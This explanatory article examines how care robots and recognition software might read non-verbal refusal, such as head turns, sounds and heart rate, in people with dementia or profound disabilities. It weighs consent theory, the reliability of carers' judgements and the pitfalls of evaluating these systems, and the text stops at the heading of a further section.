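# Refusal and non-verbal communication as binding input for assistive and care AI

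## What is a refusal without words, and what would make it binding?

A care system is any robot, device or software that uses AI to give, prompt, monitor or document care. Some help people eat, wash or move about, while others watch for falls or remind people to take their medicine. Many of the people they serve cannot reliably say no in words. Some have lost their speech, some never had much of it, and others know what they want but cannot control the muscles needed for speech. They refuse in other ways, such as closing the mouth, pulling back an arm or leaving the room. Human carers have always had to work out what such behaviour means and whether to carry on, but with a machine, somebody has to decide much of this in advance.

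In an invented case, Anna has advanced dementia and lives in a care home. She speaks a few words on a good day and can no longer feed herself. At lunch a robotic arm scoops up mashed potato and holds the spoon in front of her lips, while a camera tracks her face so that the arm can find her mouth. After three spoonfuls she turns her head towards the window and keeps it there. She may be full, the food may be too hot, a tooth may hurt, or she may be watching a bird on the sill. The arm's programmers have already decided whether it will follow her mouth, wait, call a carer or withdraw.

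### The people and the machines

Much of the research concerns people with dementia, who are probably also most of the people affected. Bennett, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *Assistive technologies for people with dementia*, cite an estimate of 46.8 million people living with the condition in 2015 and 131.5 million by 2050. They describe technology including memory aids, satellite tracking, companion robots and smart homes, and warn that it can harm as well as help. A tracker may let a woman keep walking to the shops alone, or it may give others a new way to watch and confine her.

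People with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities have a very severe intellectual disability together with physical and often sensory impairments. Most communicate through sounds, gaze, muscle tension and movement, and rely on people who know them well to interpret these signals. The technology used in their care includes hoists, seizure alarms and experimental software meant to classify their expressions. Minimally speaking autistic people use few or no spoken words, but how much they speak is a poor guide to how much they understand. They may be given therapy robots and teaching programs, and many use a speech-generating tablet to communicate.

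Someone severely paralysed by motor neurone disease or a brainstem stroke may reason as well as anyone, and may have bought and set up the feeding arm herself. She needs a deliberate channel, meaning an agreed way of answering without speech, such as a switch, a look or a brain signal. Anna has no such channel, so other people, or the arm, must interpret what she does.

Barcelona has one of the larger current deployments. The city bought 600 social robots, 400 for private homes and 200 for homes for the elderly, at a base cost of about 3.8 million euros, according to Barcelona City Council's *Pilot project with 600 social robots to improve care at home* (2025). Catalan News' *Barcelona to purchase 600 social robots to boost home care services* (2025) reports that the contract allows an extension of up to 1,000 units. The intended users are elderly people in the early stages of cognitive decline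 and dependency. *Robots bailarines brindan apoyo y compañía a las personas mayores de Barcelona*, a Reuters report by Ferrer and Waldersee (February 2026), describes a 67-year-old woman whose robot wakes her, reminds her of her nine o'clock medicine and carries a camera that staff can switch on remotely in an emergency. A councillor told Reuters that the city wants the robot itself to detect danger and alert professionals.

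Reuters reported that all 600 robots had been deployed. In November 2026, *В 250 барселонских квартирах уже поселились роботы-компаньоны*, on the Russian-language news site Noticia, put the robots in about 250 flats, with installation still going on, so it is safer to treat 600 as the number bought than as the number in use. Most of these users can presumably still say no aloud. But early decline often gets worse, and if the robot is still in the flat by then, a user may refuse by walking into the kitchen while it talks.

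### What people do instead of saying no

A refusal signal is any word, sound, movement or bodily reaction that may mean a person is declining what somebody is doing or offering. The definition includes "may" because these signals are often hard to read.

The Resistance-to-Care scale, a standard list in dementia research, scores thirteen behaviours: turning away, pulling away, pushing away, pushing and pulling together, grabbing an object, grabbing a person, pressing the limbs against the body, hitting or kicking, saying no, crying, threatening, screaming or yelling, and clenching the mouth. Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *Nurturing Attentiveness*, applied it to 26 video recordings of 14 people with advanced dementia, filmed in English care homes and family homes during tooth-cleaning, shaving, nail-cutting and similar care. They divided the recordings into 44 five-minute sections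 and found refusals in 32% of them. In family homes, people mostly pushed away. In care homes, the most common refusal was saying no, so some people with advanced dementia can still refuse in words.

That 32% is not a rate for dementia care in general, because caregivers picked activities they thought the person would not mind having filmed, nobody recorded bathing or toileting, and the researchers deliberately included both people with a reported history of refusing and people without one.

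A person can refuse food by turning the head away, spitting it out, letting it fall from an open mouth or clamping the mouth shut. *Validation of the Spanish version of the Edinburgh Feeding Evaluation in Dementia* (Saucedo Figueredo, Morilla Herrera and colleagues, 2018) lists the first three behaviours, and *Development and Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Feeding Difficulty Index* adds the fourth. Both papers class them as feeding difficulties, and one factor in the original Edinburgh scale, a questionnaire for nurses, is called "patient obstinacy or passivity". The category makes sense for a nurse worried about weight loss, but a developer who trained a feeding arm on records that use these terms would be training it to treat Anna's head turn as an obstacle to getting food in.

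The thirteen behaviours don't include going still or walking out, though one woman in the videos ended her tooth-cleaning by walking out. Someone who freezes, stares past the carer and lets the care continue scores nothing for refusal, yet she may be objecting as strongly as someone who kicks. A machine that detects only movement or force will also miss this kind of objection.

### Consent, capacity, assent and dissent

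The vocabulary of consent and refusal comes largely from medicine and research ethics. In *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, Largent, Morain and Karlawish (2026) explain it for people who may be cognitively impaired. Consent is an informed and voluntary decision, which means that someone has told the person the relevant facts, she has understood them, and nobody has pressured her into the answer.

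Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision, and without it consent is not valid. Legal tests usually ask whether the person can understand, retain and weigh the information and communicate a choice. Largent and her co-authors name four abilities:

- comprehension, or grasping what the information means;
- appreciation, or seeing that it applies to oneself;
- reasoning, or weighing the options;
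- choice, or communicating a consistent answer.

The difference between comprehension and appreciation is easy to miss. In a drug trial, for example, a person who comprehends randomisation can explain that it is like flipping a coin, while a person who appreciates it sees that she herself might get the placebo.

Capacity applies to a particular decision rather than to a person as a whole, which is why they advise that "one should never end a sentence with capacity". Anna very probably lacks the capacity to agree to a feeding plan that weighs choking against malnutrition. That doesn't settle whether she can decide about the next spoonful, and nobody is going to assess her capacity between mouthfuls.

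Assent is affirmative agreement by someone who may be unable to give legally valid consent. It requires at least a minimal understanding of what is happening and some way to communicate a choice. In research, a surrogate, someone entitled to decide on the person's behalf, must also consent. Dissent is an objection, spoken or not. According to Largent and colleagues, a person can dissent without giving a reason, and generally without showing that she has understood anything. If she keeps objecting after a reasonable effort to find and relieve the cause of her distress, her dissent should normally be binding, even when her surrogate is willing to consent. If her response remains ambiguous, the researchers should typically leave her out of the study.

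Some studies assess assent one episode at a time. *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads* describes filming caregivers as they moved people with dementia from one place to another. The researchers asked for assent close to each recording, accepted a non-verbal sign of willingness to cooperate, and left people out when they could not tell what the person was expressing. *Use of dementia care technologies to increase engagement* describes a hospital ward that tried out care technologies, where an allied health assistant judged assent and dissent from words, facial expressions and body language.

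These research rules carry over only partly to helping Anna eat lunch. Someone left out of a study usually loses little, so respecting every doubtful no does little harm, but Anna may miss a meal. Largent and her co-authors allow a narrow exception where a study offers the person a direct benefit that she cannot get elsewhere, so even in research the force of dissent depends partly on what is at stake for her. The asymmetry between assent and dissent does carry over. Opening her mouth counts as assent only with some further evidence that Anna understands, while turning away may be dissent whether or not she knows what a robot is.

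### Kinds of consent between people and robots

Robotics researchers had mostly treated questions of consent as user preferences, such as whether people like a robot to approach from the front. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, argued that consent deserves study in its own right. They borrowed their categories from the American law of intentional torts, which deals with wrongs such as unwanted touching and unlawful confinement. Under that law, consent can make lawful what would otherwise be battery, such as a punch in a boxing match. The law recognises several kinds of consent, which depend to different degrees on what the person wants.

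Actual consent is a state of mind, the person's own willingness, and the signal is only evidence of it. Consent is express if the person puts it into words and inferred if others gather it from her conduct, as when a diner hears "may I?" and holds out his arms so the head waiter can take his coat.

Consent is merely apparent when a person is unwilling but the other party reasonably believes they are willing. For example, a nurse might take a woman's blood pressure without knowing that she cannot bear being touched. The nurse has an excuse only until they find out. The case of a feeding arm is much the same. If a person has accepted three spoonfuls, there is some reason to offer a fourth, but turning their head away removes much of that reason.

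In presumed consent, the actor knows that the person has not agreed but reasonably believes that she would if asked, as when someone pushes a child out of the way of a car. Presuming consent requires strong justification, and the standard cases are emergencies or trivial contacts like a tap on the shoulder.

Constructive consent goes further, because the law treats it as given even when the person openly objects. For example, a police officer may make a driver wait at the scene of an accident while the driver demands to leave. Sarathy and his co-authors call this form controversial. An arm that kept feeding Anna because any reasonable person would want to eat would be relying on something very similar.

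They add reluctant consent, which matters more in ethics than in law. A taxi driver takes a route through a district where his passenger once suffered something terrible. She says nothing, but looks away from the windows or closes her eyes. The driver might have a legal defense, but they argue that he still ought to notice and look for another route.

Sarathy and colleagues also distinguish cues that grant consent, deny it, withhold it for now, revoke it after an earlier yes, or attach a condition. A diner who holds a flat palm over his glass and says "not yet" is withholding consent, so the waiter should come back later. Anna's head turn could be a denial (not this food), a withholding (not until I have swallowed) or a revocation (I have had enough), and each calls for a different response. They conclude that the robot's software needs built-in mechanisms to suppress or interrupt even automatic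 behaviours when consent changes. They leave it as a research question whether a robot should act on a cue at once or ask for confirmation first.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. It also fits Anna's case imperfectly, because the legal categories it uses presuppose someone able to consent. It notes that the law does not accept consent from a person without capacity, and that robots working with such people must take account of this, but it does not work out how. Later work has not closed the gap. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) still found little literature that comprehensively addresses informed consent to robots, and *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that meaningful consent is hard to obtain in dementia care.

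### Why going along is not agreeing

Silence similar to the taxi passenger's also occurs in everyday care. Backhouse and colleagues had a category for people who were "tolerating uncomfortable care". They also recorded winces or grimaces in 37.5% of the care-home sections and 35% of the family ones, slightly more often than they recorded refusals. Some sections contained both, and pain can make people wince even at care they want. Still, a system that counted every section without a refusal as agreement would have misclassified some of them.

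One of their cases shows how muddled the evidence can be. A family caregiver is trying to clean her mother's teeth. The mother tells her to be quick, asks for the brush, lets go of it twice and says twice that she does not want to. The caregiver reassures her, coaxes her and carries on. The mother briefly holds the brush and opens her mouth, then shouts at her daughter not to do it. After two minutes, the mother walks out with her teeth uncleaned. A camera trained to detect an open mouth would have detected one, despite her repeated refusals. The researchers suggest that the caregiver's persistence may have produced the mixed messages, in which case some of the apparent assent was a result of pressure.

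Dependence has a similar effect. *How do persons with dementia participate in decision making* raises the concern that patients felt obliged to take part because the request came from a caregiver they relied on, though it also notes that a familiar face made people less anxious. Anna doesn't need to please a robotic feeding arm, but she may well associate it with the care home and feel obliged to accept the food.

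An open mouth can be a misleading sign that a person with dementia is willing to eat. Saucedo Figueredo and colleagues report that refusing to eat is usually among the first feeding difficulties in dementia, while leaving the mouth open comes late and indicates severity. A robotic arm that uses an open mouth as its cue to feed would therefore classify the most severely affected people as the most willing to eat.

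### Four levels of authority

Suppose that the arm has detected Anna's head turn correctly. It remains open what the turn can make the arm do. One can picture four levels:

1. **Ignored as noise.** The turn is a disturbance to be corrected. The arm recalculates the position of Anna's mouth and brings the spoon round to the window side.
2. **Used as information.** The turn counts as one consideration among others, such as how much she has eaten and how hot the food is. The arm may pause, offer a drink and try again, or it may carry on because her intake is low.
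3. **Triggering escalation.** The arm moves the spoon away and hands the decision to a named carer, and feeding stays suspended until she has looked at Anna. If she resumes feeding although Anna is still refusing, that is an override: care against a refusal on someone else's authority.
4. **Acting as a binding stop.** The arm ceases to feed, whatever it calculates about calories or benefit.

These levels are meant as an explanation and don't come from any standard or statute. A real system may combine them. For example, a feeding arm could treat a head turn as a binding stop for that spoonful and escalate the question of whether to continue the meal.

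A system can treat refusal as noise even if its designer isn't callous. Any controller built to keep a spoon in front of a moving mouth will follow the mouth as the person turns away, unless it is programmed to stop. Better face tracking alone would only make the arm follow more accurately. A cheap arm that gives way when pushed gives the push a great deal of authority without interpreting what it means.

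At the other end, a binding stop can do harm. Among the 262 people with dementia and feeding difficulties in the Spanish validation study, about 35% were malnourished and another 50% were at risk of it. If the arm stops for good whenever someone turns their head, some people who only turned to look at something will go hungry. This is the main reason to treat the signal as information or to call a human instead. The reason for a binding stop is that the other levels allow Anna's need for food to outweigh her refusal in what the arm or the carer does next. In some situations, the law already makes the objection decisive.

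A binding stop also needs a scope. A turned head might refuse the fourth spoonful, the potato, the whole lunch or any further feeding by machine, and the gesture alone does not show which. The stop needs a duration too, because an arm that withdraws and comes back every ten seconds obeys each refusal but still wears Anna down. The stop binds only the arm, so a carer may still sit beside Anna and offer her the potato with an ordinary spoon. If Anna takes it, she was refusing the robot.

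## How well can carers and machines read a refusal?

A carer who has fed Anna every day for two years will probably read her head turn better than a stranger would. It is hard to say how much better, because Anna cannot tell anyone afterwards whether the carer was right. Researchers can measure how far carers agree, ask how confident they feel, or compare their readings with bodily signals such as heart rate, but none of these methods can establish what the person meant. A machine trained on carers' readings is subject to the same uncertainty and adds errors of its own.

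### What familiar carers understand

Okamoto, Kojima and colleagues (2022) write in *Characterizing eye-gaze positions of people with severe motor dysfunction* that even familiar caregivers cannot understand the communication of people with cerebral palsy on 67% of occasions. Cerebral palsy is a group of movement disorders caused by early damage to the brain. If that figure were correct, carers would be poorly placed to teach a machine what these people mean.

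The eye-gaze paper's figure of 67% for how often carers fail to understand non-verbal expressions is probably a mistake. Its source is a survey by Cockerill, Elbourne and colleagues (2013). *Speech, communication and use of augmentative communication in young people* assessed the speech of 224 people aged 16 to 18 with cerebral palsy affecting both sides of the body. Sixty-seven of them, or 30%, had speech that was mostly or wholly unintelligible even to familiar adults, and somebody seems to have read that count as a percentage. The survey also graded how intelligible each person's speech was, not how often carers understood non-verbal expressions.

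The original survey is more encouraging. In it, 89% of parents and carers said they could communicate one to one with the young person, which means many must have understood someone whose words they could not make out. But these answers are self-reported, and parents may not notice the messages they miss.

In *Consistency, context and confidence in judgements of affective communication in adults*, Hogg, Reeves and colleagues (2001) showed 24 service providers 12 video clips of four people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities, all of whom the providers knew. In each clip, the person was reacting to something a tester had presented, and the providers judged whether the person liked or disliked it. Individual judgements varied considerably, but the group was fairly consistent about which clips showed more liking. The average of 24 opinions was therefore informative, but in daily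 care a person may have only one carer present, whose opinion may be far from that average.

The staff watched every clip twice, once knowing what the tester had presented and once not knowing. Knowing significantly changed their judgements of four clips, usually by making them more extreme. For example, they judged a pleased reaction as more pleased when they knew that the person was supposed to like the item. They may have been right to use this context as evidence, but they may also have seen what they expected to see. In the same way, a carer who believes that Anna loves mashed potato has a reason to think she turned her head to look at the window, rather than to refuse the food.

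Carers can also agree on what a behaviour means and be wrong. Kildal, Stadskleiv and colleagues (2021), in *Increased heart rate functions as a signal of acute distress*, studied 14 people in Oslo, aged 14 to 62, who had intellectual disabilities and could communicate very little. Their carers mostly agreed about what each person's behaviours meant. But when the researchers monitored heart rate in everyday life, 11 of the 14 had increases that seemed to indicate pain or distress in situations where nobody had suspected it. Carers thought a 36-year-old woman was happy to see the apparatus that helped her stand, but it was wrongly adjusted and had probably been hurting her.

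People may stop using signals that their carers miss. A parent in *Developing a theory of change to improve the implementation of communication support* describes a daughter who tapped on the settee when she wanted the toilet. Some carers didn't pick it up, so she got annoyed and stopped tapping. The same could happen with refusals. If turning her head never stops the spoon, Anna may give up turning it, and she would then appear increasingly cooperative in the arm's records. According to *Assessment and management of the communication difficulties of children with cerebral palsy*, parents who find a child hard to interpret tend to build conversation around the signals they understand, which gives the child fewer chances to develop others.

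### One movement, several causes

*Machine learning-based classification of the movements of children* (Herbuela, Karita and colleagues, 2022) describes two children at a school who would not eat. One closed his mouth when the spoon came near, and the researchers classed this as a refusal. The other was sleepy, hardly opened his mouth and would not take the food, and they classed this as a physiological response. A camera might record much the same thing in both cases. Neither child wants the food being offered, though the first may want different food and the second may want a nap.

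Pain is another common cause, and carers often infer it from behaviour. The nurses in *Intellectual disability nurses' challenges in medication management in primary health care* struggled to assess pain reliably in people who could not report it, and relied on agitation, aggression, mobility and facial expression. Someone who is frightened or dislikes being washed may show the same signs.

Fear can depend on events the carer knows nothing about. Four people in the Oslo study had a raised heart rate at the sight of an electric patient lift, which carries a person through the air in a sling. A fifth, a woman of 31, had fits of trembling and sweating, two of them while she was in the lift. She had fallen out of it some months earlier. A system that reported her as resisting transfers would have described her behaviour correctly but left out the fall, the most important fact about it.

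Carers may discount a reflex even when the movement that triggers it hurts. When a carer straightens a spastic arm to get it into a sleeve, the muscle pulls back whether or not the person objects. Kildal and colleagues found that such stretching raised the heart rate of three people. In a 48-year-old man, it did so on 25 of 27 occasions. After he had botulinum toxin injected into the muscles that bend the elbow, he could extend the arm himself while being dressed. His resistance may well have been a reflex, but the stretching had apparently hurt him.

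Anna may also fail to recognise the metal arm as something that feeds people. If so, a carer's explanation, or just the carer's hand on the spoon, could change her response completely.

The signals differ from person to person. Korving, Sterkenburg and colleagues (2022), in *Designing pain visualisation for caregivers of people with special needs*, point out that people with severe or profound intellectual disabilities may show distress by freezing or laughing. A system that always reads laughter as pleasure would misread such a person's distress, and stronger laughter would make it more confident in the error.

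### From a sensor to a probability

A recogniser is software that uses measurements of a person to infer what she is doing or feeling. At Anna's lunch, those measurements could come from a camera, a microphone, a wristband or a force gauge in the robot's joints.

Even this first stage can fail. Okamoto and colleagues showed people with severe motor disabilities a 52-second cartoon and tracked their gaze. Of 47 participants with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities, 12 gave no usable gaze data. Only eight of the other 35 looked at the screen for at least half the film, compared with 42 of 48 healthy participants. The researchers also left out people who disliked the eye-tracking, which was considerate but illustrates a general problem with such data, which come from people who tolerate the sensors.

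The software next reduces the raw signal to features, which are quantities that may help distinguish one behaviour from another. It might use the video of Anna to compute how far her head has turned from the spoon, how long she has held it there and how wide her mouth is open. Somebody then has to label the clips. A carer might watch several hundred and mark each one "refusing" or "not refusing". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its answers match these labels as closely as possible.

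A very simple model, with invented numbers, would combine two features in a score:

z = −3 + 0.05 × (head angle in degrees) + 0.8 × (seconds held)

It would then convert the score into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If Anna turns her head 40 degrees and holds it there for two seconds, z is 0.6 and the probability of refusal is about 0.65.

Suppose, however, that Anna always sits with her head 15 degrees towards the window. Measured from her own resting position, she has turned by only 25 degrees, so z falls to −0.15 and the probability to about 0.46. This adjustment is called per-person calibration, and it can reverse the verdict. Kildal and colleagues used a basic form of it, counting a heart rate as raised if, for more than five seconds, it stayed more than one standard deviation above that person's average for the day. The threshold was 76 beats a minute for one woman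 and 106 for one man, so a reading of 80 would have been high for her and below average for him.

The probability needs checking. If the model outputs 0.65 on a hundred occasions, about 65 of them should be refusals. Whether to stop feeding at 0.65 is a separate decision, which depends on whether it is worse to miss a refusal or to stop when there was none.

### When the right answer is a carer's guess

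Developers usually test a recogniser on clips kept back from training, and call the share of its answers that match the labels its accuracy. If the labels are a carer's interpretations, this number measures how often the recogniser agrees with the carer, which can differ a great deal from how often it reads the person correctly.

If a carer labels 100 clips of Anna and, unknown to anybody, gets 80 right, a model that agrees with her on 75 clips will have a reported accuracy of 75%, but its true accuracy could be much lower or higher. In the worst case, it has learned all 20 of her mistakes and disagrees with her only on clips she labelled correctly, so it is correct on 55. In the best case, it disagrees with her on all 20 mistakes and on just five of her correct labels, so it is correct on 95.

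The worst case matters because carers' mistakes probably follow patterns. If staff mistake a distressed man's laughter for enjoyment, they will label it that way in clip after clip, and a model will learn the wrong label as easily as a correct one. More recordings labelled by the same staff would only reinforce the error.

There are some partial remedies. Several carers can label the same clip independently, which at least shows where they disagree. A bodily measure can provide evidence against their shared view, as heart rate did with the standing apparatus. The carer can also act on her guess and see what happens. *Machine-learning-based investigation on the inclusion of location and weather parameters* (Herbuela, Karita and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the Japanese school project, describes a nursing-home patient who was making sounds and bending and stretching his leg at 11.40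 in the morning. The caregiver took this as hunger and told him that she would prepare his lunch, and he stopped. His response supports her guess, though he may just have been glad that somebody came. To test for a refusal in the same way, the carer can take the spoon away and watch whether Anna relaxes.

### Children with profound disabilities

The school study is a rare quantitative attempt to have machines interpret this group's behaviour. Herbuela and colleagues filmed 20 children aged 8 to 16 with their caregivers during morning greetings, lunch and breaks, in 105 sessions totalling 30 hours. Fifteen of the children had profound intellectual and multiple disabilities, and most of the others had severe or profound intellectual disabilities. Whenever a caregiver interpreted something a child did, an investigator entered it in an app, which added the time, location and weather. The resulting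 dataset contained 291 behaviours made up of 676 separate movements.

People did most of the detection. Two raters watched the videos at slow speed and noted which movements each behaviour involved. *Integrating Behavior of Children with Profound Intellectual, Multiple, or Severe Motor Disabilities* reports their agreement as a kappa of 0.95 for vocalisations and 0.70 for facial expressions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. These figures measure agreement on what the children did, such as pointing or frowning, and not whether anyone understood it. A working device would have to detect the movements itself and would make further errors.

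Four experts then sorted the behaviours into categories. Where they disagreed too much, they talked until they reached an acceptable level of agreement. They dropped the category of behaviours with unknown interpretations, along with a small one called "positive". That makes sense for training, but it removes from the test some of the hardest cases, which a device in a classroom would still have to interpret.

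The researchers compared four standard kinds of model. With two categories, the best average accuracy was 74.7%, but this has little to do with refusal. The categories, "response" and "action", separate behaviour that requires the caregiver to do something from behaviour that doesn't. Refusal appears only in the seven-category version, as part of a category called "negative", and there the best average accuracy was 47.1%. That is better than the roughly 14% expected from random guessing, but on average the model found only about 40% of the cases in each category.

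Even a model with a perfect score would not have identified refusals as such, because its categories put them under other headings. They placed a sleepy child who would not take his food under "physiological response", and could count looking away as an emotion. Anyone using such a model in a feeding arm would have to redefine the categories by whether the child wants the food.

INSENSION, a more ambitious European research project for the same group of people, aimed to use cameras and other technology to recognise whether a person was showing pleasure, displeasure or neither, and whether she was protesting, demanding or commenting. The system would then suggest a response to the caregiver. The "protest" category is close to what a care system needs to recognise. However, Herbuela and colleagues complain that the project's published study gave too little detail about its methods and accuracy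 for anyone to replicate it.

### People the machine has never met

Adding time, place and weather data improved the school results. With two categories, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 71.6%. Some of this gain may come from useful context, as when a caregiver interprets a signal differently because it is nearly lunchtime. But the day was the most important feature, and latitude and air pressure also mattered, which suggests that the model may have partly learned when and where the data were recorded.

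Herbuela and colleagues split their data at random within categories and describe no separation by child or session, so episodes from the same child and day could appear in both the training and test sets. If a child called to his teacher ten times one Tuesday, and eight of those episodes were used for training and two for testing, the model could learn to associate that day's date and air pressure with "calling" and classify the two test episodes correctly without using his movements. The scores are therefore better evidence of how well the model would classify further episodes from the same children, perhaps from the same mornings, than of how well it would work for a new child.

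In *The Need to Approximate the Use-Case in Clinical Machine Learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) compared two ways of dividing data between training and test sets: splitting records at random and splitting them by person. They used real smartphone data and simulations. Random splitting often made the algorithms look far more accurate than they were on new people. Almost half of the clinical prediction studies they reviewed had used it.

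A stricter test for the school data would train a model on 19 children, test it on the twentieth and repeat this until every child had been left out once. That may be too strict for a device that first adapts to its user. If a feeding arm is to spend a week learning Anna's habits, a fair test would train it on her first week and test it on her second. The developer can't fairly mix the two weeks together and then advertise the result as performance in a new home.

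### Sounds without words

When a person's face is out of view or hard to read, a machine can still use the sounds they make. The main public collection of these sounds, *ReCANVo* (2021), holds 7,077 clips, most of them between half a second and four seconds long. The clips come from eight people who each had fewer than ten spoken words or word approximations. *Quantifying Speech Production Coordination from Non- and Minimally-Speaking Individuals* reports that they were aged 6 to 23 and had autism, cerebral palsy or genetic disorders. A close family member labelled the sounds as they happened, in everyday surroundings (Johnson, Narain and colleagues, *ReCANVo*, 2023).

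Because a mother in the room knows that the bath is running and that her son hates baths, she can probably label his sounds better than a stranger can. But her label may rest more on the bath than on the sound, and the model receives only the sound. Researchers can instead ask outsiders to rate clips. *Affective ratings of nonverbal vocalizations produced by minimally-speaking individuals* (2022) presents 78,624 ratings of how aroused and how positive the sounds seemed. Such ratings describe the impression a sound makes, which may also differ from what the person meant.

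*ChildVox* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the collection in a wider benchmark of children's sounds. The models had to give each clip one of six labels: delighted, dysregulated, frustrated, request, self-talk or social. None of the six is refusal, though a person might refuse with a frustrated sound or with one that her family labelled as a request to stop.

They scored the models by macro-F1, because plain accuracy misleads when some labels are rare. If Anna refuses one spoonful in twenty, a machine that never reports a refusal is 95% accurate. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's reports that are correct, with recall, the share of the real cases that it finds:

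F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, with rare labels counting as much as common ones. A machine that never reports a refusal has a recall of zero for refusals, so its F1 for that label is also zero.

BabyHuBERT, a model already trained on recordings of children, had the best score on the full collection, 0.446. On a smaller set with evenly balanced labels, Qwen2-Audio, a model that processes both audio and language, scored 0.514 after training on the benchmark's data. An older audio model scored 0.500, but with at most 50 test clips per label, the difference could easily be due to chance.

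General-purpose models did much worse without such training. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.224 at best, while random guessing among six balanced labels would score about 0.17. AudioFlamingo3 scored 0.157 even after training, though its score is a weaker measure of hearing because the model often described the clip instead of giving a label. Still, a carer who plays a cry to an off-the-shelf assistant and asks what it means should expect little more than a guess, even if the reply is fluent.

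Feng and colleagues warn that disagreement among human labellers may limit the scores. They also prohibit clinical, diagnostic and surveillance uses of their models, which seems to rule out many of the care systems that might use them.

### Hearts, sweat and pain scores

Heart rate avoids some of the problems with reading faces and voices, because a person doesn't have to control her muscles to show it. In the Oslo study, caregivers changed how they cared for eight of the 14 participants because of heart rate readings. They gave some participants more reassurance in the lift, and moisturised one woman's nails before filing them. But heart rate also rises with pleasure. The researchers attributed increases in three participants to joy during car rides, films or, in one case, physiotherapy accompanied by laughter.

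A heart rate above the threshold means little on its own. If a person's heart rate followed a bell curve, it would be more than one standard deviation above her average about 16% of the time, whatever was happening to her. The researchers also had to look at what was happening, and whether her heart rate rose each time the same event recurred. It rose every time in only six of the 11 people with apparent pain or distress. Kildal and colleagues say they do not know their false positive and false negative rates.

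Carers had believed that physiotherapy hurt three participants, but heart rate measurements did not support this, which allowed more extensive treatment. The carers may have been wrong. But a person may object to something that doesn't speed up her heart, and long-lasting pain may not raise heart rate at all. If staff treat a calm pulse as permission, they could overrule a refusal that they had read correctly.

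Korving and colleagues describe a system in which sensors in a sock measure skin conductance, which changes with sweating. The sock sends its readings to a phone, where a trained algorithm separates signs of pain from other signals. Their paper focuses on the display, which they designed in close consultation with parents and care staff. It had to distinguish clearly between "pain" and "no pain". This suits a carer looking after several people, but it hides the difference between a borderline pain reading and a clear one.

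PainChek, an Australian app for people who cannot report their pain, relies more on the carer. Its software examines a short video of the face for nine small movements associated with pain. The carer then answers yes or no to 33 further items about voice, movement, behaviour, activity and the body, and the app adds up the total. In validation studies with care-home residents who had dementia, the totals correlated at about 0.9 with the Abbey Pain Scale. An observer fills in that scale too, so the studies largely compared one set of human observations with another. The correlation is useful evidence that the app does the same job as an existing scale, but much weaker evidence that either accurately detects pain.

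A pain score also isn't enough for a feeding arm to detect refusal, because Anna can refuse the potato when she isn't in pain and still want her lunch when she is.

### Agitation is a poor substitute for refusal

Work on dementia has concentrated on agitation, a broad term for restlessness, shouting and aggression. Spasojevic and colleagues (2021), in *A Pilot Study to Detect Agitation in People Living with Dementia Using Multi-Modal Sensors*, collected data from 17 patients in a specialised dementia unit over 600 days. The patients wore a wrist device that recorded movement and bodily signals, and the researchers looked for the combination of features that best identified episodes of agitation. A pilot of this size can show that a wristband picks up something relevant, but it can't establish how well the detector would work in other homes.

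Agitation detectors may help staff arrive before somebody gets hurt, but they are poorly suited to recognising refusal. The International Psychogeriatric Association's definition of agitation, which many researchers use, lists resisting as an example of physical aggression, along with hitting and biting. A detector built on that definition would report a woman's pushing away a flannel as a symptom. A wristband could also miss quieter refusals, since somebody who says no and closes her mouth may hardly move her wrist.

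A system that detects resistance to care would need information about what the carer or robot was doing at the time, because pulling an arm away means something different during dressing than during a dance. A feeding arm already tracks its spoon's position and movement, so it can check whether Anna turned away as the spoon approached or was already looking elsewhere.

### How much can a face reveal?

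Many of these systems analyse faces, and psychologists disagree about how much anyone can learn from a face. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for the common belief that facial expressions show emotions, for example that a scowl shows anger and a smile happiness. They asked whether angry people reliably scowl, whether people scowl specifically when angry, and whether both hold across cultures and situations. They also asked whether the studies had established what the person felt, since observers can agree that someone looks angry when that person isn't.

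They concluded that people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but often express anger in other ways and often scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. A scowl is therefore some evidence of anger, but a system that reports anger whenever it detects a scowl will often be wrong.

Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) replied in *Mapping the Passions* that the traditional model of six emotions, each with its own facial expression, was too narrow a target. In their view, people express many more emotional states, often blended and in varying degrees, through the voice and body as well as the face. For *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) ran a neural network over six million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to accompany similar situations across the world. This is good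 evidence that faces vary systematically with circumstances. But the network was trained on people's judgements of how faces looked, and nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt, so this study has the same label problem on a very large scale.

*Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled studies that had measured both the emotion and the face. The average effect size for an emotion occurring together with its predicted facial expression was only 0.13 for complete expressions, and 0.23 when partial ones counted too. The sceptics seem to have the stronger case on whether a machine can read one person's emotion from one facial configuration. Cowen and his co-authors argue persuasively that faces carry more information than the six stock expressions suggest, but a feeding arm would still need the context to use it.

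Most of this research concerns people with ordinary control over their faces, which many people in care lack. Pain may be easier to read from the face. Kildal and colleagues cite an experiment in which Benromano and others applied painful pressure to non-communicating people with intellectual disabilities. They found that facial expression, analysed afterwards from video, indicated pain more reliably than heart rate did. But in Kildal and colleagues' own study, only some participants had facial expressions that others could interpret.

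A feeding arm needs to detect whether Anna wants the spoon. Her turning away as it approaches is better evidence of that than a scowl, and the arm can measure the turn without inferring whether she is angry. But she may have turned to look at a bird on the windowsill, not to refuse the potato. Telling the two apart would require a camera that also covers the window, or a carer who looks there.

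## How can someone give a deliberate yes or no without speech?

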